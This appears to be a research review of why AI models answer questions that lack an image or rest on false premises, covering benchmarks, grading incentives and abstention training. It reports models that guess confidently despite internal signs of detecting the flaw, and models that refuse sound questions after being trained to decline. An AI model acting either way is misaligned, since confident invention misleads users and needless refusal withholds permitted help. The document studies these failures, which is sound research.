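Models do much worse without the image when they have no answer options to choose from. In *HumanVQA* (2026), which gave options, GPT-6 Luna fell from 88.4% to 54.3% without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asked for answers in the model's own words, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. Its few successes were mostly on questions with two possible answers. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drop for six smaller open models, from 40–69% to 5–9%. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty,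 but answer options clearly supply much of what a model needs to answer without the image.

A model that has never processed an image can answer questions about images using cues in the wording. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading vision model they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its developers had released it a year before the benchmark appeared, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training. It must have learned which answers usually go with which wording, including how common various findings are.

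Other answers look more like inferences about the missing picture. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo on questions about visual illusions without the images. The model scored 88% on motion illusions, higher than several models that were given the images, presumably because the usual answer is that nothing moves. On pictures of abnormal things, such as a hand with six fingers, it scored under 3%, when random guessing would give 28%. A model that inferred a normal hand would make this mistake. The low score might also come from choosing "Not sure", which was always available and never correct.

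In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that both happen, with some answers coming straight from the text and others from false visual content that the model builds internally. They trained simple classifiers on the activity inside two models, and these could partly tell answers that stayed the same without the image from answers that depended on it. This shows an internal difference between the two groups, but it doesn't establish that the model had constructed a picture.

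Training gives a model little reason to avoid either habit. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model that uses the image V with the best one that ignores it. For a question Q with answer A, the difference in training loss is

$$L_{\text{ignore}} - L_{\text{use}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the wording gives no clue, ignoring the image costs 0.69. If the wording already predicts the answer 95% of the time, it costs only 0.20. Nothing in the loss concerns missing images, just as nothing in a text classifier's loss concerns shuffled sentences.

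The remedy is also similar. Ahmed and colleagues trained models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. The rate of unsupported answers on these inputs fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. But the trained models also sometimes declined when the image was right. One model did so between 3.5% and 25% of the time, depending on the training run.

### Does a model ignore the question when it has one?

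A model that can answer without the question or the image may still use that input when it is present, as with the premise in natural language inference.

Removing every question that a model can answer without the images doesn't settle whether it answers that way when it has them. Asadi and colleagues did this for three models and removed 77% of MicroVQA. If three models guessed independently among five options, luck alone would remove 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. The filter had kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the low score understates how much the model gets from the images.

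Contrast sets are a better test. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) pairs questions that have the same two options but different right answers. For example, when the options are "the sun" and "the rain", the right answer is "the sun" for one question and "the rain" for the other. A model that uses only the options will choose the same one both times and get exactly half right.

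To avoid writing new questions, they searched six existing datasets for pairs in which the right answer to each question closely resembled a wrong option in the other. This produced a contrast set of 820 questions. They then ranked 12 models by accuracy on the original questions and on the contrast set. The rankings were nearly the same, with correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 and 0.91. At those values, about 62 or 63 of the 66 pairs of models stay in the same order.

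Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to the options. The result supports that, but it is weaker evidence of how much the models relied on the options in general. If all 12 had relied on them equally, the ranking would not have changed. Counting the pairs in which a model gets both questions right would be more informative, since a model that ignores the question would score zero.

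BenchMarker provides some indirect evidence on newer models. If models used shortcuts even when they could see the question, flagged questions should be easier. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 73% on flagged questions and 77% on the rest, and removing the flagged ones left the ranking unchanged. The flagged questions may be harder in other ways, which could hide a small benefit. The clearest warning comes from Super GPQA, where GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R, without reasoning, did almost as well from the options alone as with the full question. Their full scores there may therefore depend heavily on cues. With reasoning, the gap widened noticeably, which means the models benefited more from seeing the question.

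## Why do chat models answer well-formed questions that make no sense?

Chat models answer senseless questions partly because their training rewards attempts at an answer and seldom rewards objections to the question. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained models only on solvable mathematics problems. Afterwards, the models almost never said "I don't know" to unsolvable ones. Much of the other evidence comes only from comparing finished models whose developers have not published how they trained them.

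A question about how an invoice's font affects profit has normal grammar and vocabulary but a faulty premise, so a classifier with an "invalid" label for shuffled text would not catch it. A chat model also isn't forced to answer by a fixed list of labels.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured how well wording alone distinguishes faulty questions from sound ones. The score is the chance that a program ranks a random faulty question as more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.50. A program that only counted words scored 0.87 on SelfAware, whose unanswerable questions are often philosophical, but only 0.59 on CREPE, a set of real questions from an internet forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. Five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters answered the faulty CREPE questions about as confidently as the sound ones. Using their confidence in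 their own answers to tell the two apart scored only 0.49 to 0.58.

### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench measures how often models object to fluent nonsense. The project page, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, lists 40 questions on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. Gostev used 13 techniques to make them sound plausible, such as inventing a framework or applying a real mechanism where it can't work. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each reply from 0 to 2, where 2 is clear pushback, 1 is a partial challenge and 0 is accepted nonsense. The graders agree about 80% of the time.

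The spring 2026 report from Arena covers 88 configurations, which are combinations of a model and a reasoning setting. These are some of the best results for particular models:

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

By 7 May 2026, the project's leaderboard had grown to 156 configurations. The newest entry, GPT-5.5 chat, clearly rejected 34 questions, partly challenged 39 and accepted 27.

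The highest-scoring model is also one of the judges, so the scores could reflect favouritism. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a pseudonymous critique that shares the project's name, checked for this in 8,000 replies. The Claude judge gave Anthropic's models 0.045 points less than the other two judges did on average, while the GPT judge gave OpenAI's models 0.261 points more. Since each judge counts for a third of the final score, neither difference can explain the gap between the average scores of Anthropic's models (1.35) and OpenAI's (0.77). But comparing the judges with one another can't reveal a bias that all three share, such as one towards short, blunt replies. Claude models' replies averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with about 3,900 for models unrelated to Claude.

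The grading also uses one score for both noticing a problem and refusing to go along with it. Ashita Orbis searched the replies graded as accepted nonsense for phrases such as "not a real concept" and found explicit signs of recognition in about 6% of them. In one reply, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave this reply zero. That score is defensible, because the user would still end up with a useless scoring system. A zero is harder to defend when the model substitutes a reasonable meaning, since Olsen and Padó showed that some odd sentences make sense in the right context.

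A more serious limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) avoids this problem by including answerable questions in its test of a small model that runs on users' own devices. The model wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, but it answered 69.1% of 110 questions with false premises, 43 to 62 percentage points more than three other small models did. Small models can therefore differ as widely as large ones on such questions.

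### Do the models notice the problem?

A model might fail to detect a false premise, or it might detect it and answer anyway. Wagner looked for signs of detection by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. On the forum questions, these scored 0.69 to 0.73, better than word counts and much better than the models' confidence. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound worked less well, scoring 0.43 to 0.67. The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about false premises that their answers don't reflect, but not enough to identify them reliably.

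*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap in reasoning models, whose internal states indicate that a problem is unsolvable but whose answers don't. Part of this internal signal may come from the wording of the questions. Wagner's classifiers scored 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware, where counting words alone gave 0.87.

Telling a model to look for false premises doesn't close the gap. When Wagner did so, the model objected to sound and unsound questions alike, with 57% false challenges. Giving the instruction only when the internal classifier flagged a question tripled the share of objections that were justified. A model can become more critical without getting better at identifying which questions deserve criticism, so a test containing only nonsense questions can be misleading.

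### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame models' guessing on right-or-wrong grading, where a guess may earn a point but "I don't know" never does. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t with each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

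$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the model's probability of being correct, p, is greater than the confidence target, t. With a target of 0.9, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure would gain half a point on average.

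The evidence here is a proof and a survey of benchmarks, not a training experiment, and it concerns unknown facts. A guess at an unknown fact may be right, but no figure for the effect of invoice fonts can be. Right-or-wrong grading would give no credit for either inventing a figure or objecting to the question. Extending the argument to nonsense questions requires assuming that a model rewarded for always attempting an answer keeps doing so when no right answer exists.

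Multiple-choice questions with no right option can test how models respond to penalties. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 mathematics questions with ten options and deleted the right one. They instructed the models to abstain if no option was valid, and told them that a right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 1. Because a model may also choose a wrong option when it can't solve the problem, the last column includes only questions that the model had answered correctly in every run before the deletion.

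| Model | Accuracy with the right option present | Chose an invalid option, all questions | Chose an invalid option, questions it could solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Lack of knowledge explains little of this, since the error rates hardly fall when questions the model couldn't solve are left out. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, because the researchers' filter may have missed options that were partly valid. On a smaller set covering many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option for 42% of the questions it could solve.

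The size of the penalty for a wrong answer made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini chose an invalid option for about 13% of the mathematics questions it could solve, whether the penalty was half a point, one point or two. If a right answer earned 4 points throughout, a model trying to maximise its score should have answered only when it was at least 11%, 20% or 33% sure, respectively. The prompt's wording mattered much more. When it stated the penalty but didn't mention that all the options might be invalid, the rate rose from 13% to 24% for GPT-5-mini and from 9% to 31% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

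Kim and Jung changed one part of the prompt at a time, so these comparisons are causal. They show that models don't reliably act on a penalty stated in a prompt, but not what would happen if developers used such penalties in training, or chose between models by scores that included them, as Kalai and colleagues would like.

### Training on problems that always have an answer

Reasoning training typically gives a model problems with known solutions and rewards it for reaching them. A model could learn from this that every problem has a solution. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training makes models less willing to abstain. The benchmark contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. For example, one question gives a drug dose per kilogram and asks how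 much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. Others depend on personal opinion, on recent events or on what the user meant. The datasets also include answerable questions. A model with 8 billion parameters classifies each reply as abstaining or not, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24% less often on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. The two were DeepSeek R1 Distill, built from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, built from Qwen 2.5 32B. They were also worse at abstaining on mathematics and science questions, although s1.1 had become more accurate on the answerable ones. They often expressed doubt in their written working but still gave a definite final answer. Among Llama models with between 8 and 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on abstention.

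Because each pair shares its original training, the drop must come from the additional training. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated models, but it doesn't identify which part of that training caused the drop. The public checkpoints of Tülu 3 help locate it. Abstention generally improved while the model learned from sample answers and then from preferences between answers, but it got worse in the last stage, when the model earned rewards for correct solutions and for following instructions that a program could check. For questions with missing facts, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during training on sample answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that those data contained few such questions.

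In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used about 40,000 competition problems to train four models by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. For some versions, they replaced part of the data with problems that another model had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary fact. Each prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct solution earned 1 point, and "I don't know" earned 1 point only when the problem was unsolvable. All other replies earned nothing.

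The table compares ordinary training with training in which 10% of the problems were unsolvable. The first two results are refusal rates on unanswerable questions, and the last is accuracy on solvable problems.

| Model | Refused, mathematics (UMWP) | Refused, facts (SelfAware) | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% |
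| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% |

In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver has to find it from the average of the rest. The researchers deleted the statement that the list starts at 1. A model with ordinary training treated the list as having 18 numbers and answered 37. The version trained with unsolvable problems answered that many lists would fit and wrote "I don't know."

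This is the best causal evidence for any of the proposed explanations, since the researchers controlled the training. However, the training lowered the three Qwen models' scores on a 2023 mathematics competition by between 7 and 10 percentage points, and the smallest model learned little about abstaining. All five tests of answerable questions covered mathematics or closely related subjects, so the high refusal rates on factual questions could partly reflect a general reluctance to answer anything outside mathematics.

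The experiment doesn't show whether models answer unsolvable problems because they assume every problem has a solution or because guessing is rewarded. Adding unsolvable problems exposed the models to questions without answers, but it also let "I don't know" earn a point for the first time. To test the effect of scoring separately, researchers could train a model only on solvable problems but deduct points for wrong answers. If the model then refused more unsolvable problems, the scoring would be at least partly responsible.

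Reasoning while answering can also do harm, regardless of what a model learned in training. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but it abstained less often on one set of unsolvable problems and no more often on another. Results with OpenAI's o1 were mixed. Ashita Orbis made 25 comparisons on BullshitBench, each of one model at different reasoning settings. Reasoning lowered the score in 11 and raised it in 8.

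The critique attributes the lower scores to the grading, which penalises long replies that give more weight to the answer than to the objection. But changes in length account for only about 14% of the variation in the changes in score, and one of the critique's examples suggests that the model's behaviour also changed. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro began its reply to a legal question by saying that the effect in question was zero. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and constructed an answer.

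### A habit of being helpful

Another explanation is that chat models learn to give replies that people like. Developers train them partly on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, and that models trained on their judgements learn to sound confident. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that people prefer replies that agree with them. A model trained on such preferences might learn to avoid telling users that their question makes no sense.

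Neither work tests this with senseless questions, and the Tülu 3 results count against the idea that training on preferences always makes a model more compliant, since it improved abstention for most kinds of question in AbstentionBench. The effect presumably depends on what the human or automated judges reward. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same pairs of replies to nonsense questions, with one copy trained to prefer the objection and the other to prefer the invented answer.

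Models can learn to associate sentence patterns with particular kinds of answer, so some of what looks like helpfulness may be a response to the form of a question. Researchers could test this by putting the same false premise in a question, a statement and a request for criticism.

### What the gap between developers can prove

Arena concludes from the BullshitBench results that rejecting nonsense "appears to be a trainable capability" rather than a by-product of size or reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly rejected 43% of the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 91%. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Larger models tend to do better, but size doesn't explain the pattern well. DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, rejected 13%, while Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, rejected 78%.

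Such differences show that current methods can produce a model that usually objects to this kind of question, but they don't show which part of the training was responsible or whether the developer intended this behaviour. Claude and GPT models differ in data, size, writing style and much else that their developers keep private. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports Gostev's view that some vendors may be losing touch with fundamentals, but the benchmark can't test that. Anthropic's published aims include training Claude to correct false premises. This makes deliberate training more plausible, but it doesn't show what the training consisted of or how much it contributed.

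Training a model on the outputs of another that handles nonsense questions well doesn't seem to be enough to make it handle them well too. Ashita Orbis compared two groups of models. According to Anthropic, the developers of the first group had trained them on large numbers of exchanges with Claude. The second group had no known link to Claude. The groups averaged 0.65 and 0.66 out of 2, respectively. The exchanges may have contained few nonsense questions, so the comparison doesn't show that the behaviour is hard to copy.

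The results with missing options also suggest that developers may be training something narrower than a general ability to doubt a question. Claude Sonnet 5 belongs to the family that leads BullshitBench, yet it chose an invalid option almost twice as often as GPT-5 in Kim and Jung's test. The two studies used different versions of the models, so this is only weak evidence. Shi and colleagues provide better evidence that training can teach a model to abstain, because they changed one model's training and measured the result. But they worked with small models and mostly with mathematics. To show the same for fluent nonsense, researchers would need to run a similar experiment on an open model and pair every senseless question with a sound one, to test whether the model had learned to tell them apart or only to object more often.
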